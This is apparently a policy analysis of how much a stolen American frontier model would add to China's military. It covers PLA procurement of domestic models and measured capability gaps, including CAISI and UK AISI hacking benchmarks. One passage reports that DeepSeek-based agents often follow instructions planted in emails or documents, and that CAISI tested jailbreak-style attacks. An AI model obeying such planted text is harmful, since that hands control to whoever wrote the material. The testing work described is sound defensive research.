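Banerjee's argument is largely right for models already released by their developers, though a six-month lag leaves more to gain from theft than the two-month lag he supposes. The main exception is still the one-off task, for which even a short lead might be enough. Greenblatt's conclusion also holds for released models, but for a different reason than he gives. After R1, states could get a model as good as o1 without stealing one, so differences between states already depended on chips and skill.

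An unreleased model's longer lead would help an army that used it directly, but the claim that stealing one could change the balance between countries depends on the model's effect on AI research. The evidence for that effect was mixed in the summer of 2026. A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found good evidence that AI was taking over more of the work of AI research, but much less evidence that this was making AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend than before, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration as of August. Both results predate the frontier models of that autumn.

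A thief might also get a smaller speed-up from a model than its developer does. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that AI was helping Anthropic's engineers more than OpenAI's, and OpenAI's substantially more than Google DeepMind's. He attributed this partly to better models and partly to how well each company had adapted to using them. A foreign laboratory that stole a model would not acquire the developer's working habits. Greenblatt also thought it possible that Anthropic's best public models were more useful to engineers than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, a thief who took an unreleased OpenAI model for research might have done better with a released one from Anthropic.

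Analysts disagree most about what a country could do with such a model. *AI Frontiers* argues that China's energy supply and willingness to build on a large scale could tip the global balance of technological power in its favour if it stole a model able to automate research. Greenblatt puts more weight on computing power, and in *AI 2027* a shortage of it keeps DeepCent at half its rival's speed even after a theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on data from rivals' models mainly helps laboratories catch up, and that to overtake the leader they have to improve algorithms and data faster than it does. A stolen research model might help with that too, but testing its new ideas would take chips. A state with few chips might therefore gain more by using the model on one or two military problems than by trying to win the research race.

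## What the Chinese military already does with domestic models

The People's Liberation Army publishes many of its purchasing notices online, and since early 2025 a growing number have named the AI model the buyer wants. Analysts in the United States have collected thousands of these notices, along with patents and papers by Chinese military researchers. They can tell from these documents which domestic models a stolen one would have to replace, and for what kind of work.

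The documents differ in what they prove. A request for proposals invites companies to bid, and the buyer may reject every bid. A contract is better evidence, although the supplier may deliver something that doesn't work. Papers and patents record what researchers tried, or merely thought worth protecting. Only systems that units use regularly add to military power, and the public record contains very little about them.

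### Requests from 2023 and 2024

The broadest survey is *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In it, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using keywords and one of OpenAI's smaller language models, which also translated the text. They included any request that might support AI or autonomous systems, even if it was only for hardware or data, but excluded medical systems.

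The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later studies. They did not count the requests in each category, since many were vague or covered several tasks. Outsiders would find it hard to check the quotations because the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld citations to documents they considered sensitive.

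The PLA wanted software for senior commanders that would gather news, social media posts and business data and use them to forecast unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Other requests were for controlling forces in the field, including a system to direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and few covered assessing the damage after a strike. At sea, the PLA wanted to follow ships by combining readings from different sensors and to recognise submarines by their sound. On land, it wanted help seeing through camouflage and telling a target from its background. It also asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, though the researchers could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics.

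Some requests were surprisingly open about sensitive work. One unit wanted a deepfake system that could replace people's faces in a video, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Another wanted a language model to collect information from across the internet and analyse the targets of influence operations. Requests for cyber operations ranged from routine network monitoring to a tool for testing encryption methods. The methods probably included one the Japanese government used until 2013, so the researchers suspect the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

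Probasco and her co-authors conclude that the PLA is experimenting with AI in every domain of warfare. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Many budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was seeking prototypes and expected little from any single project. It seemed especially keen to counter American advantages at sea and in space, and to use AI advice to compensate for officers whose judgment it does not trust. The researchers could not establish whether any supplier had produced something that worked. Even so, they warn that the American lead in frontier models does not guarantee that American forces will put AI to use faster than the PLA.

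Much of this list has little to do with the kind of model a thief would take from OpenAI or Anthropic. A program that recognises submarines needs training on sonar recordings, which an American AI company is unlikely to have. A stolen general-purpose model might help engineers write such a program but would not replace the program itself. The requests in which a language model would do the work itself mostly involve reading intelligence, drafting plans, hacking and influencing people.

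### Requests that name a model

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military and defence-industry procurement documents by late May 2025. The earliest dated from February, the month after DeepSeek released R1. The total counts some documents more than once, so the number of projects was lower. References to Alibaba's Qwen models and to ChatGLM, from the company Zhipu and Tsinghua University, were much rarer.

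Two more reviews followed in October 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of distinct documents from the previous six months in which the PLA explicitly sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so these documents were a tiny share of the total, though most notices presumably have nothing to do with AI. The second review, by Reuters, appears in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Reuters reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. They could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown saw.

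The twelve-to-one ratio is weak evidence of a strong preference, because it comes from a small sample in the months when DeepSeek was most famous. Later accounts contain a wider mix. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article drawing on three years of procurement documents, McFaul and Bresnick found requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and others.

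The most recent evidence comes from two committees of the US House of Representatives, which published a joint report on 20 November 2026. The committees were mainly investigating American companies that use Chinese models, as House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains. They also examined Chinese military purchasing records, some of which appear in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026):

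- In October 2024, the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, where staff could adapt them.
- In January 2026, it sought servers for a command system that would support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May, apparently also of 2026, it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with four model families: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. All four had to run on an internal network with no internet connection.

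A buyer that specifies four model families can switch to whichever is best. The PLA's baseline therefore rises whenever any of several Chinese developers releases a better model, and an estimate that tracked only DeepSeek would miss some of the improvement.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 is thinner than it first appears. IANS describes notices dated 2 July, for a medical records system, and 10 July, for a cyber training facility, but does not give the year. The cyber training notice included the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which McFaul and Bresnick quote from a notice of March 2025, so those two notices may belong to one project. CSET and Recorded Future both quote the same phrase from a request for a system to detect disease outbreaks. Adding up the totals from these studies would count some projects twice.

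### How far each use has got

#### Intelligence

Language models have probably come closest to regular military use in intelligence work. In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek system that could translate documents, extract important facts, write reports, analyse flight paths and compare images. Haver identified three likely purchases or attempted purchases of generative AI for intelligence, and 15 more that were plausible but unconfirmed. Only one of the three, a disease-warning system, had a known winning bidder, a Beijing company called Zhongke Wenge.

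In a patent application of October 2024, researchers at a defence laboratory of Norinco, a large state-owned arms manufacturer, proposed fine-tuning a version of ChatGLM on military intelligence. They would turn five kinds of intelligence, including reports from human sources and intercepted signals, into nine datasets and have military specialists check the fine-tuning examples. Users would choose from prepared instructions that gave the model a role, a task, the background, the data and the form of answer required. The researchers expected the model to help at every stage of intelligence work, from deciding what to collect to judging whether the result was accurate. Haver does not assess whether the system worked, and warns that developers and sellers of such tools have reason to exaggerate.

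The Chinese software company TRS wrote in its 2024 annual report that it had supplied its intelligence model to customers including several defence departments and two military universities. TRS had begun building on a DeepSeek model in April 2024, before R1 existed, and added R1 by March 2025. If the company's account is accurate, some PLA institutions were using a domestic language model before DeepSeek became famous. However, the universities may have bought it for teaching or research, so the sale is not evidence that analysts at a headquarters relied on it.

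#### Planning and command

The evidence on command systems consists largely of requests and research. In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also strange, because the planners would have to assess a scenario every 17 seconds for two days. If the system did assess more than 200 scenarios a second, conventional simulation software probably did most of the calculation, and DeepSeek may have set up the problem or summarised the results.

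DataExa, a company that lists several PLA commands as clients, advertises a "military large model" for more than 70 uses, including combat command. Haver found that the company probably built it with Chinese and foreign models, including ChatGLM and Meta's Llama. The advertisement does not prove that any commander has used the product in an exercise or operation.

#### Drones and vehicles

In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early example of DeepSeek's military use. It is the closest to a finished weapon-related product in any of the reviews, but Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built, and the extent of their deployment is secret. The language model is unlikely to be steering the vehicle, because it takes seconds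 to write an answer. It may interpret orders or plan the route while other software drives.

The public record contains proposals for using DeepSeek with drones. McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets.

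#### Cyber operations and propaganda

In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range that would include DeepSeek and other large models. A cyber range is a closed network on which personnel practise attack and defence. Another unit sought a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. According to IANS, the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

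The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees inferred from this with "moderate confidence" that the unit and Zhipu were in regular contact, but they did not report what the two discussed. A hacking unit that works directly with a developer would have little reason to advertise for a model, so public notices may understate cyber use more than other military uses.

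#### Weapons design

One of the few direct statements of use comes from a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. In 2025 he said in the Chinese press that his team was using DeepSeek, and he praised its potential for aeronautical research. DeepSeek was a source of national pride in that press, and his remark does not show how much the model contributed.

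In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. It planned to use them with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B to model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects, work presumably related to how radar and heat sensors detect them. The two models have 70 billion and 32 billion weights, about a tenth and a twentieth of R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek-70B was probably a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, in which case it was only partly Chinese.

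The laboratory's choice suggests military users don't always run the best model available to them. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run R1 itself, but smaller models take less computing power to fine-tune and may be good enough. In the earlier example of 100 engineering tasks, the best domestic model completed 74 and the stolen model 80. Suppose the design bureau uses a smaller model that completes 55. Switching to the best domestic model would add 19 tasks, and the theft would add only six more.

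### The contractors

The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without dealing with their developers, because other companies can download the weights, adapt them and sell the PLA a complete system. According to the Jamestown Foundation, private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. An earlier CSET study found that state-owned companies were still the PLA's leading AI suppliers overall. Both findings can be true because DeepSeek contracts are a small and recent part of the market, and for those contracts, adapting a free model quickly matters more than a long history of supplying the army.

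Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with 266 employees, won one of the largest of these contracts. It may work on classified projects, and its systems run mainly on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from all military procurement for a year for submitting falsified documents in a bid. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article by the policy analyst Charles Sun copied on QOSHE, uses the case to warn against measuring military AI by the number of contracts. Sun argues that demand has outgrown the supply of capable companies, which tempts bidders to overstate what they can deliver.

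One fraudulent bid weakens the case for treating a contract as proof of capability, though it does not show that the company's earlier systems failed. If a shortage of competent contractors is holding the PLA back, stealing a better model would not fix that shortage.

### Doubts among PLA experts

Chinese military researchers have written openly about these difficulties. CSET earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare, in which Chinese defence experts described technical obstacles that could keep the PLA from getting the full benefit of AI. Haver and Jamestown found more specific complaints about language models.

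Chinese military researchers' most common concern about language models is reliability. In June 2024, the team that built ChatBIT on Llama, which included researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and civilian universities, wrote that language models invented facts too often for direct use in intelligence work. Other researchers at the academy warned that the models' limits could have catastrophic consequences in a command system. Defence institutes that evaluated DeepSeek reported that response times varied and that they could not reliably reproduce results when the network was under strain. They had also run too few tests to be confident in the statistics.

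Some of the published evaluations are doubtful. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, experts at an army artillery academy considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, though they found that V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two are the same size. Another paper gave DeepSeek's size as an eighth of GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. PLA officers who rely on such papers may choose the wrong models.

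Data is another obstacle. Researchers at the academy complained in 2023 that they had too little suitable text for training models on defence technology, partly because state secrets are difficult to use. They also feared that foreign intelligence services would plant convincing fake documents for Chinese models to collect.

A stolen frontier model would probably reason better and make fewer mistakes than the domestic models of 2024. But it would come without the PLA's secret files, and planted documents could mislead it too. Officers would still have to test it before trusting it with decisions about targets.

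### Why the PLA might keep its domestic models

Official policy favours Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick found that many of the procurement documents required domestic products, and the state's *xinchuang* programme promotes replacements for foreign hardware and software. Buyers may set such rules aside when the foreign product is better. Over two years, Reuters found 35 patent applications by military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Buyers who make exceptions for American chips might make one for an American model.

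Chips are a more practical reason to use domestic models. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek for running well on Huawei processors, and contractors already sell systems that combine the two. A Jamestown analyst found that the PLA was turning more to suppliers who claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this. If the trend is real, a growing share of the PLA's computers will suit domestic models, while engineers would have to adapt an American model written for other chips.

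Support from suppliers may matter still more. The PLA can name DeepSeek in a public notice and invite any company in the country to build something with it, which it could hardly do with a stolen model. To keep the theft secret, it would have to restrict the work to a few trusted organisations, which might not include the companies that have been quickest to adapt DeepSeek. The maker of a domestic model can also fix faults and supply new versions. Chinese developers have good reason to oblige the government. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help leading companies survive heavy losses.

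None of the procurement studies compares domestic and American models on PLA orders, manuals and reports, which are in Chinese. A model with more Chinese training data might handle the military terms in them better. But strength in Chinese would not be enough for much of the intelligence work that the PLA wants to automate, which also involves reading English. One patent application, for example, is for a tool that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites.

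China's distrust of foreign software is both political and technical. Researchers at a Chinese police university warned in 2024 that ChatGPT might bring Western values into intelligence work without anyone noticing. Chinese officials speak of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control over their own systems. Yet PLA inventors have named Llama, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in their patent applications, and military researchers have trained domestic systems on American models' outputs, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

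A stolen model would carry a technical risk, because its American owner would know its weaknesses better than the thief did and could look for inputs that make it fail. American analysts can also download DeepSeek's models, so using a Chinese model reduces this risk less than it might seem. Some PLA researchers fear that DeepSeek's open code would help an enemy manipulate it. The PLA could reduce the risk by secretly fine-tuning a stolen model or a DeepSeek one, though this would not remove every inherited weakness.

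These considerations matter most for systems with many users. An assistant for every headquarters would need many contractors, thousands of domestic chips and regular updates, so the PLA would probably build it on a Chinese model even if a stolen one scored somewhat higher. A small team of hackers or weapons designers could work in secret on a few servers with smuggled American chips, so it would have much less reason to reject a better stolen model.

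## How far behind Chinese models are: tests and estimates, 2025 to 2026

Even a small PLA team with smuggled chips would want a stolen American model only if it was clearly better than the best Chinese one. Some of the most detailed public measurements of this gap come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests American and Chinese models. CAISI and most private researchers express the gap in months, and their figures for general-purpose models range from a few weeks to about ten months. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests.

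Some researchers compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 the two comparisons mostly involved the same models, because the best open-weight models were Chinese.

### From test scores to months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take a Chinese model's score on a benchmark, find the first American model that scored at least as high, and count the months between their releases. If the first American model to score 60 came out in January and the first Chinese model to do so came out in September, the lag is eight months, whatever American models scored in between. This method measures how long China took to match past models, but a thief would care more about how long China will need to match the stolen one, which could be shorter or longer.

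A single benchmark rarely stays useful for long, because once every new model scores above 95 per cent, the test can no longer show which models are better. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore used different benchmarks for different periods when it compared open and closed models. Another solution is to combine many tests into one scale.

CAISI does this with item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model gets a number for capability and each task gets a number for difficulty, and CAISI chooses the numbers that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On its scale, the formula is:

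chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − capability) / 400))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. Every additional 400 points of capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 per cent of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 22 per cent of the time. The difference in success rates is smaller on easier tasks. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 99 per cent of the time, V4 Pro should solve it about 88 per cent of the time.

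CAISI converted the 800 points into months by finding an American model of similar capability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the leading models are improving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones and that the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. The leading closed model could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the leading open model could. If the closed model managed 12-hour tasks, the open one would manage tasks of about seven hours.

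If the closed models' doubling time fell to three months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean they could complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the trailing models could. The benefit of stealing an American model could therefore grow even if China stayed the same number of months behind.

### CAISI's tests of general ability

CAISI published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. V3.1 was the best of the three, but CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent and V3.1 solved 40 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 and V3.1 scored 89.0.

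Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly described the results for hacking but not for general knowledge, where a stolen GPT-5 would have added almost nothing.

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40 per cent on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, but Kimi scored 50.5 per cent on a second hacking benchmark, compared with 36.7 for V3.1. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults reported in real software, Kimi scored 56.2 per cent and V3.1 scored 54.8. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics contests, by 93.1 to 91.8 per cent, but trailed it on the other, by 84.3 to 91.9.

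CAISI also found that the model repeated Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time when users asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. That slant could mislead an intelligence analyst who asks in Chinese how a foreign government sees a dispute.

The eight-month estimate comes from the test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI ran in April 2026 and published on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects and gave each subject equal weight. The scores, in per cent, show how uneven the gap was:

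| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
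| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School contest mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School contest mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School contest mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only about two months before V4 Pro. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the last six benchmarks and scored slightly higher on four of them. Almost all of the eight-month gap came from the first three benchmarks.

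CAISI's next full test, published on 8 July, covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that the model's overall capability matches that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. That is two months shorter than the lag for V4 Pro, but the gap may not have narrowed by that much, because the new results left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done worst. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, slightly below V4 Pro.

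A stolen model could also be better at resisting manipulation, which tests of ability don't measure. An AI agent that reads emails or documents may follow instructions planted in them. In September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. That would be a serious weakness in an intelligence system that reads material an enemy may have written. By July 2026, none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but American closed models still held out longer against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model.

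### Why other measures show a smaller gap

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the gap over time, gives a lag of 2.2 months for the same model. The page uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Since the model is the same, the tests must account for most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates.

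#### The case against CAISI's figure

Critics object that outsiders cannot check part of CAISI's evidence. The tasks in PortBench are secret, and CAISI had promised but not yet published a full description of the benchmark when it released the eight-month estimate. CAISI is also part of a government that wants to show that American AI is ahead, and officials readily use its findings for that purpose, as Lutnick's statement shows. The technology news site The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap CAISI reports with independent measurements in which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

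CAISI's choice of subjects also affects the result. It gave five subjects equal weight, but for V4 Pro it reported only one hacking benchmark and one abstract reasoning benchmark, so each of those tests had far more influence than any of the three mathematics contests. CAISI also tested V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the full score statistically.

There are good reasons to keep tests secret, however. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. They can also train models on similar problems and publish only the favourable results. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a public test, to check that it was running V4 Pro properly.

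Evidence from outside the government also supports CAISI's estimate. CAISI tested models on a set of ARC-AGI-2 problems that the ARC Prize Foundation, a private organisation, wrote and keeps mostly hidden. V4 Pro scored 17 percentage points below Opus 4.6 on that set. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed ones on eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on nine public ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore what one would expect from a set of benchmarks that includes hidden tests, and it cannot be due to PortBench alone.

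Distillation might also produce this pattern, if copying American models' answers helps most with familiar kinds of question.

#### Leaderboards and percentages

The smallest estimates come from leaderboards. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has reported a gap of a few per cent on one leaderboard. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

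On the best-known leaderboard, run by the company Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings on a scale similar to CAISI's. Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,455, a gap of 3 per cent. The rating formula implies that voters would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. But the scale's starting point is arbitrary, so Arena could subtract 1,000 points from every rating without changing the voters' preferences, and the gap would become 9 per cent. For this reason, nobody can convert such a percentage into how many months behind the Chinese model is, or into a share of military usefulness.

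Votes also reflect what ordinary users ask for. Many of their requests are easy enough that both models answer well, and voters may then prefer the clearer or friendlier answer. A leaderboard is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a model would draft a routine message, but a poor guide to whether it could find an error in a complicated guidance program.

#### The dispute over Kimi K3

The measures differed most on Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Fable 5 was only about five weeks old. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

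Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

Other measurements were less dramatic. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and found that K3 was 95 days behind on the day Moonshot published its weights. The Decoder (2026) noted that K3 was close to the American leaders on popular benchmarks but well behind them in mathematics and hacking. CAISI's published test of K3 covered only hacking, so it can't settle whether Fedasiuk's claim about general ability is right.

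The hidden tests deserve more weight in estimating what a stolen model would add to new and difficult tasks, such as modelling an unfamiliar weapon, because an army would have no published answers to train on. For translation, summaries and routine programming, the public tests and leaderboards suggest that a stolen model would add little.

### The gap in hacking

Hacking needs its own estimate because Chinese models have lagged more in it than in most other subjects, and because it is the only military activity that these benchmarks test at all directly. The testers switched off the American models' separate safety filters, as a thief could, so the results roughly compare a stolen American model with a free Chinese one.

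#### The British estimate

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far the leading open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

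The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from beginner with some technical background to expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. V4 Pro matched a model that was five months older.

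The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, but a long attack is closer to what a military hacking unit would attempt.

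The Chinese models' lower prices partly make up for this. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on short tasks that both always solved. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. These are the developers' prices. A thief would pay only for the computing, which may cost a good deal more or less.

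For the price of one run with Opus, a hacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 97 per cent of the time. But extra attempts are useless if the model cannot manage one of the steps at all. Repeated failures would also alert a real network's defenders, which the simulated network lacks. A stolen model that succeeded on the first attempt could be worth far more to a military unit than the difference in price suggests.

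#### The joint test of Kimi K3

A week after K3's release, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives results from "The Last Ones" and from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a version of V8 with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

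K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on the same test. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can make the target run any program. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

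The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Moonshot was hosting K3, they ran only some of their tests, and K3's place on their overall hacking scale depends on ExploitBench alone. They did not give the lag in months, but CAISI's earlier ExploitBench results offer a rough guide. GPT-5.5, from April, had scored 41 per cent, so K3 was probably at least three months behind on this test.

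These results are the clearest public example of what a theft might have added. In July 2026, a hacking unit using K3 had a model that could not take full control of any of the 41 targets. With a stolen copy of one of the best American models, it could have expected to take control of about half. ExploitBench supplies the flaws to exploit, but the unit would have had to find its own.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

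That advantage may have lasted only about three months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as fears grew about AI-assisted hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Removing hacking material from the training data, an unusual restriction, cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. K3 scored 33 per cent on the same test, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

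Moonshot's test was probably ExploitBench, or something very close to it, because the two institutes had measured K3 at 32 per cent, one point from Moonshot's figure. The government's results for a single model have varied by more than that. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 per cent on ExploitBench in early July, and the joint test gave it 24 per cent two weeks later. If the tests are the same, K3.1 Pro scored higher in October than the leading American models had averaged in July. However, Moonshot ran the test itself, and the score can change with the amount of computing a model may use and the software around it.

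Z.ai had also made a large advance by August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score. On another benchmark, CyberGym, it scored 84.5 per cent, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Z.ai and several Chinese security companies used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Windows and Android. The article reads like an advertisement, and it gives no figure for how many flaws an American model would have found in the same software.

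Progress on one public benchmark can overstate progress in hacking generally, since a company can train its model to attack browsers. Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on this index but is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The index therefore either does not yet include K3.1 Pro or ranks it below GLM-5.3. Neither institute has published a result for K3.1 Pro on the simulated network, where the ability to sustain a long attack matters most.

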